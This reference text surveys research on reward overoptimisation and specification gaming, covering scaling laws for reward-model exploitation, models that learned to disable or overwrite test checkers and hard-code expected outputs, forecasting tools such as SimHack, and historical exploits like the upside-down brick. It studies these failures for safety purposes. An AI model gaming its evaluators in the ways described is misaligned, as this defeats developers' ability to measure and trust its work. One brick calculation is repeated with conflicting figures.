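The best-known measurements of overoptimisation, in which the proxy keeps rising while the target falls, come from OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how much one can safely optimise against a learned reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges. Gao and colleagues used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train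 smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score R, which starts at zero, fitted these formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β how strongly further optimisation reduces it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For instance, if the score peaks at the best of 100 samples, it would take about 5 million samples to lose the whole gain.

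Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held. They had therefore predicted how severe the exploitation would be. But the prediction relied on gold scores from weaker optimisation, and a developer without a gold model would have to collect human judgements instead.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and β changed smoothly enough with size to predict the highest gold score each size would reach. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little, as models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this could change if more capable models began to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

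Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same result, so a divergence that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for another.

### Errors that depend on the target

Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to regressional Goodhart and β mainly to extremal Goodhart. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors the target always rises with the proxy. Heavy-tailed errors could explain it, but Kwa and colleagues found light tails and suggest instead that the errors were not independent of the target. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post on the same subject, assumes independence in order to study regressional Goodhart. According to its discussion, others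 had already studied the extremal kind.

Later work shows how dependence can cause a decline even with normal errors. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the scores of right and wrong answers follow separate normal distributions. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n sampling helps at first and then does harm. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

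n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the turning point comes at about 7 samples. If it is 1.25, the turning point comes at about 3,000. A developer can use the formula to make a definite prediction, but a small error in measuring the standard deviation can make that prediction wrong by a factor of hundreds.

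Gui and colleagues also prove that if the proxy's errors are normally distributed and largest for bad answers, selecting by the proxy can give worse results than choosing at random. In one simulation where too much selection did harm, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 83 per cent.

Heavier tails aren't always worse either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the largest errors tend to occur where the target is lowest. Selection then drives the target to its minimum, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail. A forecaster who compared two such proxies only by how heavy their tails are would wrongly judge the lighter-tailed one safer.

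### Later evidence and safe limits

The rise and fall described by Gao and colleagues has appeared in many other settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n sampling on school mathematics problems, and finds that accuracy keeps improving if the selection rule penalises unusual answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that choosing a robot's actions from more candidates increasingly favours actions whose scores are too high. Choosing randomly, but with a higher chance of picking higher-scoring candidates, helped only modestly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes, and that repeatedly retraining the reward model slows the decline, with diminishing gains.

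Other studies confirm that proxies fail mostly because of errors among the highest scores. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy that was inaccurate only in that region looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but failed as the divergence grew. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) recommends comparing the whole distribution of proxy and gold rewards, because comparing averages can miss differences at the top.

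Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the possible gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p reflects how widely each comparison applies. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The safe value of K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling also grows with the logarithm of n, so ten times as many comparisons should support about ten times as many samples. The reward improves much more slowly. If p is 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about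 10 per cent.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted dependence on data fitted the highest gold scores closely, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Because p is hard to measure, the formula is better at predicting how a safe limit should change with more data than at predicting the limit itself.

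A small KL divergence during training is not enough to show that a model is safe. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent within the first 45 of 476 training steps, while its logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. This looks like catastrophic Goodhart, although the logged figure may be an average per token, because a divergence of 0.007 between complete answers could change accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points. Part of the measured fall may also be due to chance, since the test had only 84 questions. A developer who relies on a KL limit needs to know whether the divergence is measured per token or over complete answers.

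### What tail measurements leave out

Measuring a proxy's errors at the extremes helps to forecast how far the proxy can be optimised before true performance falls, and how much performance will be lost after that. It can also help to predict when exploitation will begin, measured in samples or KL divergence rather than days. It does little to predict what form the exploit will take, because two reward models can have identical error distributions and overrate entirely different answers.

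*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model trained on it apologised persistently until training collapsed. Measuring the reward model's errors at the extremes might have shown that its highest scores were unreliable. But to identify apologies as the reason in advance, someone would have had to read the highest-scoring answers, and the starting model would have had to produce enough apologies for the pattern to be visible.

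## Whether the optimiser can find the exploit

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight language models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Each model received one file containing the problem and another containing the program that checked the answer. It could rewrite both, so it could earn the full reward by making the check always pass. Only two models learned to cheat during training, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

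All eight models had the same proxy and the same evaluator, so a forecaster who examined only those would have made the same prediction for every model and been wrong about some. The models differed in reachability, meaning how likely the optimiser is to find an exploit during its search and how much search that takes. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that scored well, so it can't reinforce an exploit the model never produces.

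Khalifa and colleagues then kept the same proxy but changed the models. They fine-tuned the honest models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which happened to cheat, and trained them again. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters now cheated in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at their peak, although a Llama model of similar size still did not. The starting model also affected the form of the exploit. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model nearly always disabled the check, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat by itself changed the target to a number it could reach.

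### The chance of a first hit

Suppose each attempt has probability p of producing an exploit that the evaluator rewards, and attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of G attempts does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ.

For example, a model might answer each question 16 times and give 256 answers per training step, which makes 76,800 answers over 300 steps:

| Chance per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 76,800 attempts |
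|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 2.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% | 0.26% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.026% | 7.4% |

A developer who read 256 answers would probably miss an exploit that appears once in 10,000, but it would almost certainly turn up during a training run of 76,800 answers. Even if the developer read 4,000 answers and found no exploit, the true rate could still be about 0.075 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval), which would produce about 58 occurrences in the same run.

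The formula gives only a minimum requirement, because finding the exploit once rarely changes a model much. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Some of these judges accept meaningless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:", as correct. Before training, the model gave 19 such answers in 174,760, or about one in 9,200. At that rate, 76,800 answers would almost certainly include at least one. One training run produced five, but the model had not begun to exploit the judge by step 300. In the main runs where exploitation took hold, the model had first received between 234 and 804 rewards for the exploit.

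*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that models trained on automatically checked tasks did not acquire reasoning patterns that their starting models lacked. If the same holds for exploits, a developer could find most of them by sampling the starting model often enough. It may not hold for systems that act over many steps, since they can encounter things in their environment that the starting model never produced.

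Sampling becomes impractical when an exploit is very rare. The research group EleutherAI instead began a model's reasoning with a few words that tended to lead to an exploit, counted how often one followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words unprompted. Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of about 600 to 100,000. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so the added words steered the model away from the reasoning that usually led to them. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits would become common, but this was an easy test because it mostly involved distinguishing a model that EleutherAI had fine-tuned on exploits from models that it had not.

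### Exploits that cost too much

An optimiser may be able to reach an exploit and still gain nothing from it. Female guppies are attracted to males with a lot of orange, but bright colours also attract predators. According to *The Colorful Sex Chromosomes of Teleost Fish*, males stay dull where major predators are present and become more colourful within a few generations where predators are scarce. *Causes of male sexual trait divergence in introduced populations of guppies* reports less orange in populations where observers had seen predators, but no detectable difference in how strongly sexual selection acted on colour, though it compared few populations and could have missed a modest difference. Someone who measured only the females' preference would have predicted equally colourful males everywhere.

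When a model uses an exploit in training, it often gives up mainly the reward that an honest attempt would have earned. Lyu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method in which the model answers the same question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. GRPO therefore tends to reinforce an exploit that a judge accepts 30 per cent of the time if the judge accepts 20 per cent of the model's other answers, but not if it accepts 60 per cent.

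The method also gives a larger boost to a success when successes are rare. In a group of eight answers, a rewarded answer receives a boost of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q),

where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. The boost is about 1.9 when q is 0.2 and 0.7 when q is 0.64, which are close to the shares that the vulnerable judges accepted on hard and easy problems. After Lyu and colleagues had made the exploits more common by fine-tuning, models exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. A forecaster who knew the judge's faults but not the difficulty of the problems would have missed this difference.

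### Model size and sudden jumps

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the first systematic attempt to measure how reward hacking changes with the power of the optimiser. They used the nine hand-made proxies that Skalse and colleagues cite, which come from simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and from an Atari game. The largest networks they trained on these proxies were 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. On the five proxies that led to reward hacking, larger networks earned less true reward.

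In four of those five cases the fall was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. One was the traffic simulation that rewards average speed. Smaller networks let a joining car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Above a certain size, the network stopped the car on the ramp instead, much as Laidlaw and colleagues' policy later did. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks and extended the trend would have predicted no problem.

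Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of optimising power. When they let the controlled vehicles choose their acceleration more precisely, the proxy stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the Atari game, the proxy and the true reward both rose at first, but with longer training the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. Gao and colleagues later measured similar overoptimisation curves.

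True reward fell for five of the nine proxies. It fell for only one of the four that gave the right quantities the wrong weights, but for three of the four that substituted different quantities for the target. It also fell for the ninth, which measured speed on only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the classification is not entirely clear, because it counts the Atari proxy as harmless although longer training on it reduced the true reward.

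A steady improvement in skill can produce a jump of this kind when an exploit requires many correct steps in a row. If it requires ten, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the exploit about once in 1,000 attempts, whereas one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes it about once in three. The jump in Pan and colleagues' results may have another cause, since a small network may be unable to represent the more elaborate strategy at all.

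In later work, more capable models do not always hack more. Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that results on how often they hack are mixed. In two comparisons of coding models, stronger models cheated more, except for one company's models in each. In *SpecBench* (2026), by contrast, stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though no model's gap was zero. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models trained on an improved reward also hacked less, but the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent.

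These results conflict less than they seem to, because a stronger model can carry out more exploits but can solve more problems honestly too. Honest solutions also earn reward, so training can reinforce them instead of exploits. Hacking should be most likely when a model can carry out the exploit but cannot solve the task honestly. Rogero cites evidence that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions.

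A model's tendency to look for exploits matters as well as its ability to find them. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models were trained on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and were very slow to learn to use the exploits, if they learned at all. They learned much faster when they were instructed to look for exploits. Estimating whether a model can use an exploit is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how often it does.

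### How common the exploit is at the start

In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Jessica Li tested whether the initial frequency of an exploit predicts how soon it takes over. A model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a hidden part of the reward paid for one particular word. Li trained the model separately for each of six words:

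| Rewarded word | Stories containing it at the start | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

The order is exactly what we would expect from initial frequency. Li concludes that no level of rarity is safe, since even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 per cent by step 100. This conclusion is too strong if it means that rarity offers no practical protection. With 128 stories per step, a word that starts at 0.16 per cent appears about once every five steps, but an exploit that starts at one in a million would appear about once every 7,800 steps. The lowest frequencies are also uncertain. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1 in 640, so the last three may be based on three stories, two stories and one story.

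Li also kept the hidden reward the same and changed the visible task, with "silver" as the rewarded word. "Silver" reached half of all answers after 38 steps when the visible task was almost impossible, after about 50 when the model already did the task perfectly, and after 58 to 77 when the model could still improve. If every answer gets the same score on the visible task, training favours answers only by their hidden reward.

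In these experiments, every occurrence of the word earned the hidden reward. Other judges may accept some exploits more often than others, so Lyu and colleagues multiply each exploit's frequency by the judge's acceptance rate to get the expected number of rewards per step, which they call its exposure. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that appears in 4 per cent of answers and succeeds 10 per cent of the time earns about 1.0 reward per step. One that appears in 1 per cent and succeeds 90 per cent of the time earns about 2.3, so it should take hold first even though it is rarer.

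To test this, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to produce 14 known exploits at different rates. In all 12 main runs that led to exploitation, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs and the highest frequency in only two. They then recorded predictions for six new runs with two exploits each, and correctly forecast which exploit would come first and the period in which it would start. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related distinction between how easily training discovers a bias in the reward and how far it can exploit that bias.

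The two studies disagree about how much a difference in frequency matters. Li found that, above a starting frequency of about 1 per cent, doubling the frequency brought the takeover forward by three to five steps. Lyu and colleagues found that doubling the exposure roughly halved the time. For an exploit that takes 40 steps to emerge, halving its frequency would add three to five steps by the first rule and 40 by the second. One would expect the first rule if the exploit grows by a constant percentage per step, and the second if it needs a fixed number of rewards to take hold. Exploits emerge in the same order under both rules, but a forecaster would have to know which rule applies to predict when each one will emerge.

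Initial exposure also doesn't determine which exploit will last. In three of the six new runs, the second exploit had replaced the first by step 300. The judge accepted the second exploit more often, and once the first made up most of each group, only a more successful answer could score above the group's average.

A strategy can also make up for a low starting frequency by working on many tasks. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that uses a toy mathematical model, suggests that reasoning about what will earn reward can come to dominate even if it is very unlikely at first, provided the training tasks are varied enough.

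### Simulating a training run in advance

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict when hacking will begin. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks. If a run never reaches that point, they count its last step as the onset. Their program, also called SimHack, learns from a few low-compute training runs how hacking spreads, then simulates a higher-compute run that nobody has carried out.

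They studied two loopholes in programming problems from the website LeetCode:

- In the first, called OVERWRITE, the instructions mention a test function but don't show it. If the model writes a function with the same name, the evaluator runs that one, so the model can supply a test that its own code will pass.
- In the second, called LAZY, the evaluator also accepts code that passes only the examples printed in the problem. The model can store the answers to those examples instead of solving the problem.

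In both, a program earns a reward of 0.5 for running and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the weaker check. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs with more than 19 million answers. A detector labelled each answer as a correct solution, a hack or something else.

SimHack ignores the billions of parameters inside the model. For each problem it keeps three probabilities, one for each label, which together form the state S. At every simulated step it draws a batch of answers B from those probabilities, then updates them:

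Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ).

The symbol ⊙ means each entry of α multiplies the matching entry of S, and ∝ means SimHack rescales the result so that each problem's probabilities add up to 1. α strengthens or weakens behaviours the model already shows, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others.

To take invented numbers, suppose a problem starts with a 20 per cent chance of a correct answer, 1 per cent of a hack and 79 per cent of something else. If a batch gives hacking an α of 2 and a β of 0.01, and leaves the rest unchanged, hacking rises to 0.03 out of a new total of 1.02, or 2.9 per cent. (The real program applies the update to changes in log-odds and smooths it over several steps.)

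Deng and colleagues fitted α and β to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, all with the same training settings. They then predicted onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight settings, which differed in the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem or the learning rate. They simulated each setting 100 times and compared the results with real runs:

| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across settings |
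|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same setting | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulation can predict onset better than real runs of the same setting because onset varies widely between runs with identical settings. The median of five runs is therefore a noisy guide to the next five, whereas 100 simulations average out much of that noise. SimHack was only slightly better than the real runs at predicting an early onset, the step by which just 20 per cent of runs would be mostly hacking, though this may be the more useful figure for a developer who wants to stop training in time.

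Both methods had an error of exactly zero in one of the eight settings, which used a lower learning rate, probably because none of its runs reached onset and all received the same final step. Without that setting, SimHack still has the lower average error, at about 12.9 per cent compared with 26.9 per cent for the other method. These figures cover only the OVERWRITE loophole. For LAZY, Deng and colleagues compare simulated and real runs in only one setting.

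The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves computing only when a developer wants to compare several settings. It also needs the starting probabilities, which Deng and colleagues estimated from 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million answers per starting model.

### What brings hacking forward

Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate can take longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. This doesn't contradict Prime Intellect's results, because Li compared words within one task and found that frequency predicted the order well when everything else was kept the same. Deng and colleagues compared different models and training settings, which also change how often honest answers succeed and how quickly each success spreads.

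Giving more answers per problem made hacking begin at an earlier step. The formula for a first hit predicts this, since an exploit with a 1 in 1,000 chance per answer has a 1.6 per cent chance of appearing in 16 answers and a 6.2 per cent chance in 64. But by any given step, a run with 64 answers per problem has produced four times as many answers as a run with 16, so the earlier onset doesn't show that hacking began after fewer answers.

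Training on easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when hacks face little competition from correct answers. This explanation fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation took hold only on hard problems. Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose four new orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones.

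A rarer hack can also overtake a more common one. With the LAZY loophole, most answers that passed only the printed examples were at first faulty attempts at a real solution. Code that stored the expected outputs was much rarer, but it eventually dominated training. Ranking these behaviours by their initial frequency would therefore not have predicted which one came to dominate.

SimHack forecasts when a model will start using an exploit that Deng and colleagues already knew about. They had a detector for it, and the simulated runs used problems from the same pool as the runs SimHack learned from. If a model found a different way to cheat, the detector would probably label it "something else", and SimHack would have no separate probability to track. SimHack can't predict whether an unknown exploit exists or what form it will take, and nobody has shown that its estimates carry over to a new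 set of problems.

### Warnings after training has begun

Some information that a forecaster lacks beforehand becomes available during training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on tests with three known loopholes. At intervals they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. The share of solutions for which the model's answers rated highly on all three questions passed 35 per cent around step 124, while cheating did not reach a sustained 25 per cent until around step 164.

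The 40-step warning depends partly on a threshold that Beigi and colleagues describe as illustrative, but the answers also helped predict later cheating after accounting for the current rate of cheating. Versions of the model that cheated less than 5 per cent of the time but scored highly on the questions were cheating 37 per cent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25 per cent for versions that had low scores but already cheated 15 to 30 per cent of the time.

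Beigi and colleagues then switched a cheating model to a complete set of tests. Its cheating fell from 40 to 3 per cent, while its score on the questions hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

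## Testing the criteria on classic specification gaming cases

Researchers have recorded cases of specification gaming since at least the 1980s. Most come from games, simulated robots and digital evolution, which breeds programs or designs by copying, varying and selecting them. To test the six features on these cases, one can turn each into a yes-or-no question about a written reward and its environment:

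- Open-ended response: does the score keep rising with some quantity after the task is done?
- Untested sensitivity: does the score come from a person, sensor, simulator or program that nobody has tried on unusual outcomes?
- Environment-bound cue: can the forecaster name a condition that makes a high score a sign of success, and that the optimiser could break without lowering the score?
- Omitted attribute: does the designer want something that the score leaves out and that would cost the optimiser time or effort?
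- Heavy-tailed error: could a single scoring error be worth more than the best honest result?
- Reachability: would random behaviour, or a series of small rewarded changes, lead to the exploit?

The reachability question makes sense only once the forecaster has a particular exploit in mind.

### The historical records

The best-known record is *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna has kept since 2018. It began with about 30 cases, and anyone can submit more. By April 2020 it had around 60, according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). By a rough count, two in five entries depend on a bug or another flaw in a simulator, game, checking program or circuit, while in the rest the score worked as written.

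*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. It presents 32 of the 90 stories received as a "greatest hits" collection, which includes legitimate surprises as well as exploits. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds 26 stories from other areas of machine learning, 16 of them newly documented.

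These historical records are not a representative sample. They mostly contain exploits that somebody found amusing or instructive, and they leave out the rewards that worked. Lehman and colleagues add that scientific papers usually describe only the final, successful experiment, so most such failures are never published.

The records may make exploits look less predictable than they are, because designers who foresee an exploit usually prevent it. A safeguard can also hide an exploit by accident. Simulations of walking robots often end a trial when the robot's torso drops too low, mainly to save computing time. Dharna and colleagues report that when one team removed this rule, a humanoid robot immediately fell over and slid along on its hips with its feet in the air.

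Hindsight has the opposite effect, and Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for it when judging the original experimenters. Nobody can say which effect is larger.

### Twelve cases

The scores in the table below are this reference's own and were assigned with the outcomes known, so they are probably too generous. To limit this bias, the imagined forecaster may read the reward and the known rules of the environment but may not search the code for bugs. A feature counts only if it bears on the exploit that occurred.

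The boat case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) and the brick case from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov and colleagues, 2017). Dharna and colleagues describe the robot hand, the StarCraft units, the radio and the Oracle. The other six cases are in Lehman and colleagues' collection. The first six exploits follow from the wording of the reward, so they could occur even in flawless software. The last six depend on flaws in the simulator, game, checking program or equipment.

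| Proxy | Exploit | Features visible beforehand | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a boat race | Boat circles and hits the same three targets | Open-ended, cue, omitted, reachable | Form |
| Height of a toy brick, as a sign that a robot arm has lifted it | Arm turns the brick upside down | Cue, reachable | Form |
| People's judgement of whether a robot hand has grasped an object | Hand hovers between the camera and the object | Untested, cue, reachable | Direction |
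| Average speed of a simulated creature over ten seconds | Creature grows tall and falls over | Open-ended, cue, reachable | Form |
| Damage to enemies and their shields in the game StarCraft II | Units let the shields recover, then attack them again | Open-ended, cue, omitted, reachable | Form |
| Whether a sorting program's output is in order | Program returns an empty list | Untested, cue, omitted, reachable | Form |
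| Swimming speed in a simulator | Creature twitches so fast that the simulator makes errors | Open-ended, untested, cue, heavy-tailed, reachable | Direction |
| Low stress on a simulated aircraft as it brakes | Software applies a huge force that the simulator records as zero | Untested | Existence |
| Match between a program's output and a reference file | Program deletes the reference file | Untested, cue | Direction |
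| Steady 25-kilohertz signal from a circuit | Circuit picks up radio waves from nearby computers | Untested, cue | Direction |
| Points in the Atari game Q*bert | Player triggers a bug that keeps adding points | Open-ended, untested | Existence |
| Presence of the Oracle, a character in the game NetHack, beside the player | Player hallucinates the Oracle | Untested, cue | Form |

The features are enough to predict the exploit's form in six cases, its direction in four and only its existence in two. They aren't enough to predict when the exploit would appear in any of these cases, because that would require knowing how often the untrained system already produced it, which the accounts rarely include.

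The answer to the question about cues is yes in ten cases, and the two exceptions are the two cases in which a forecaster could have predicted only that an exploit existed. This agreement is partly circular, because every exploit breaks some condition that linked the score to success, and most of the difficulty of predicting an exploit is thinking of that condition beforehand.

Heavy-tailed error appears only once, because reading a reward's definition isn't enough to tell how its errors are distributed. That requires measured scores, and accounts of these cases rarely include enough of them.

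Seven of the twelve cases meet the reachability criterion, but optimisers found the exploits in the other five too. The researcher who evolved the aircraft's braking software expected a good solution to take many generations, yet nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. Failing to see a route to an exploit is therefore weak evidence that an optimiser won't find one.

Another scorer might reasonably change some of these entries. Someone who knew that people saw the robot hand from a single viewpoint might have predicted exactly where it would go, which would raise that forecast from direction to form. The forecast for the tall creature could drop from form to direction, since a forecaster might have expected it to roll.

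### The upside-down brick

Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Random movement almost never achieves this, so the arm learned nothing when only completed stacks were rewarded. They added smaller rewards for earlier stages. In one version, the reward was 0.125 for bringing the arm's fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for getting that brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for stacking it.

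They add, in describing the rewards, that such a height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". This clearly states the condition that links the score to success, so a forecaster can then look for a way to raise the measured height without holding the brick.

Whether an exploit exists depends on which point of the brick the program measures. Krakovna and colleagues explain that it measured the height of the bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned over, even if the brick isn't lifted. Flipping a brick also takes less skill than gripping and raising it, so an arm that moves at random is likely to discover flipping first. These two facts are enough to predict the form of the exploit.

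But someone who read only that the brick must be 3 centimetres above the table would probably have missed it, because those words don't specify which point on the brick. Popov and colleagues attribute the flip to "the wrong reference point". A forecaster needs the formula the computer uses, because a summary may leave out the detail that matters.

Popov and colleagues also report that the arm sometimes held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would end the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. A forecaster could have predicted this with arithmetic. In the most detailed version of the reward, holding the brick close to the right place earns almost 0.5 per time step. If 100 steps remain, releasing the brick means 10 steps without reward, and a failed attempt earns nothing more, then holding on earns about 50 and an attempt earns an average of 90 times its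 chance of success. Holding on therefore earns more unless the arm would succeed more than about 55% of the time.

Letting go therefore earns more reward on average only if the chance of success is above about 56 per cent. An arm that has barely learned to grasp will succeed less often than that, so one would expect it to keep holding the brick. It then gets little practice at stacking, which makes the problem hard to correct with further training.

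### The evolved radio

In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. According to Dharna and colleagues, the pair made the task harder by leaving out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's rhythm. The search could only rearrange connections among transistors and switches on a real circuit board. The score rewarded any measurable signal, a frequency close to 25 kilohertz, and steadiness.

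One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. Tracks on the circuit board were acting as an antenna, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory instead of producing its own oscillation.

A forecaster could have predicted from two details of the score that the search would amplify an outside signal that briefly looked steady. The score rewarded any signal, even noise, which favours circuits that amplify whatever is already there. The equipment also measured each signal for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of a 25-kilohertz wave, so a signal that varied over longer periods could still seem steady.

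That forecasts the direction of the exploit. To predict its form, the forecaster would have had to name the source of the signal, and nothing in the score favours computers over other possible sources, such as the mains supply, the lights or the measuring equipment.

In an earlier experiment, Adrian Thompson had evolved a circuit to tell two frequencies apart. Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit. Anyone who knew this could have expected circuits evolved on real hardware to use physical effects that no designer had listed. But there are so many such effects that this expectation does little to narrow down the form an exploit would take.

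### Proxies that held

A checklist that gives a warning about every reward is useless, so it also needs testing on proxies that optimisers pushed hard without any known exploit. The accounts by Dharna and colleagues and Lehman and colleagues include several, and five of them are scored here in the same way:

| Proxy | Features visible beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go (AlphaGo) | None | Moves that experts at first took for mistakes |
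| Money won at poker (Libratus) | Open-ended | Huge bets that professionals later adopted |
| Correct output of an evolved switching program on every possible input | None | A program that looked too short to work, but did |
| Complexity of quantum states in simulated optical experiments | Open-ended, untested, cue | A new way to use a known physical effect |
| Flatness, stability and lightness of a table | Untested, omitted | Several usable designs |

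If any yes counts as a warning, the checklist flags all twelve exploited proxies but also three of these five. A stricter rule that requires both a breakable condition and a visible route to an exploit flags seven of the twelve and none of the five. That is a better balance, but the sample is tiny, and knowing the outcomes made it easy to pick a rule and five proxies that would give a good result. The rule needs testing on rewards whose results nobody has seen.

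The poker program Libratus shows why an open-ended score isn't dangerous in itself. Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars when the pot held only 100 or 200, which human experts associated with bad play. A forecaster might have correctly predicted extreme bets from the unlimited reward for winnings. But the designers also wanted the program to win money, so there was no difference between the reward and their goal for it to exploit.

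The physicist Mario Krenn had a program search for arrangements of crystals, mirrors and other optical equipment that would link particles of light in complex ways. He expected a limit of nine dimensions, a measure of how many joint states the particles can share. When the program found a state with ten, he suspected that something was wrong. Someone using a checklist would have suspected a fault in the simulator. After several days, Krenn and his supervisor worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, which nobody had applied to this problem.

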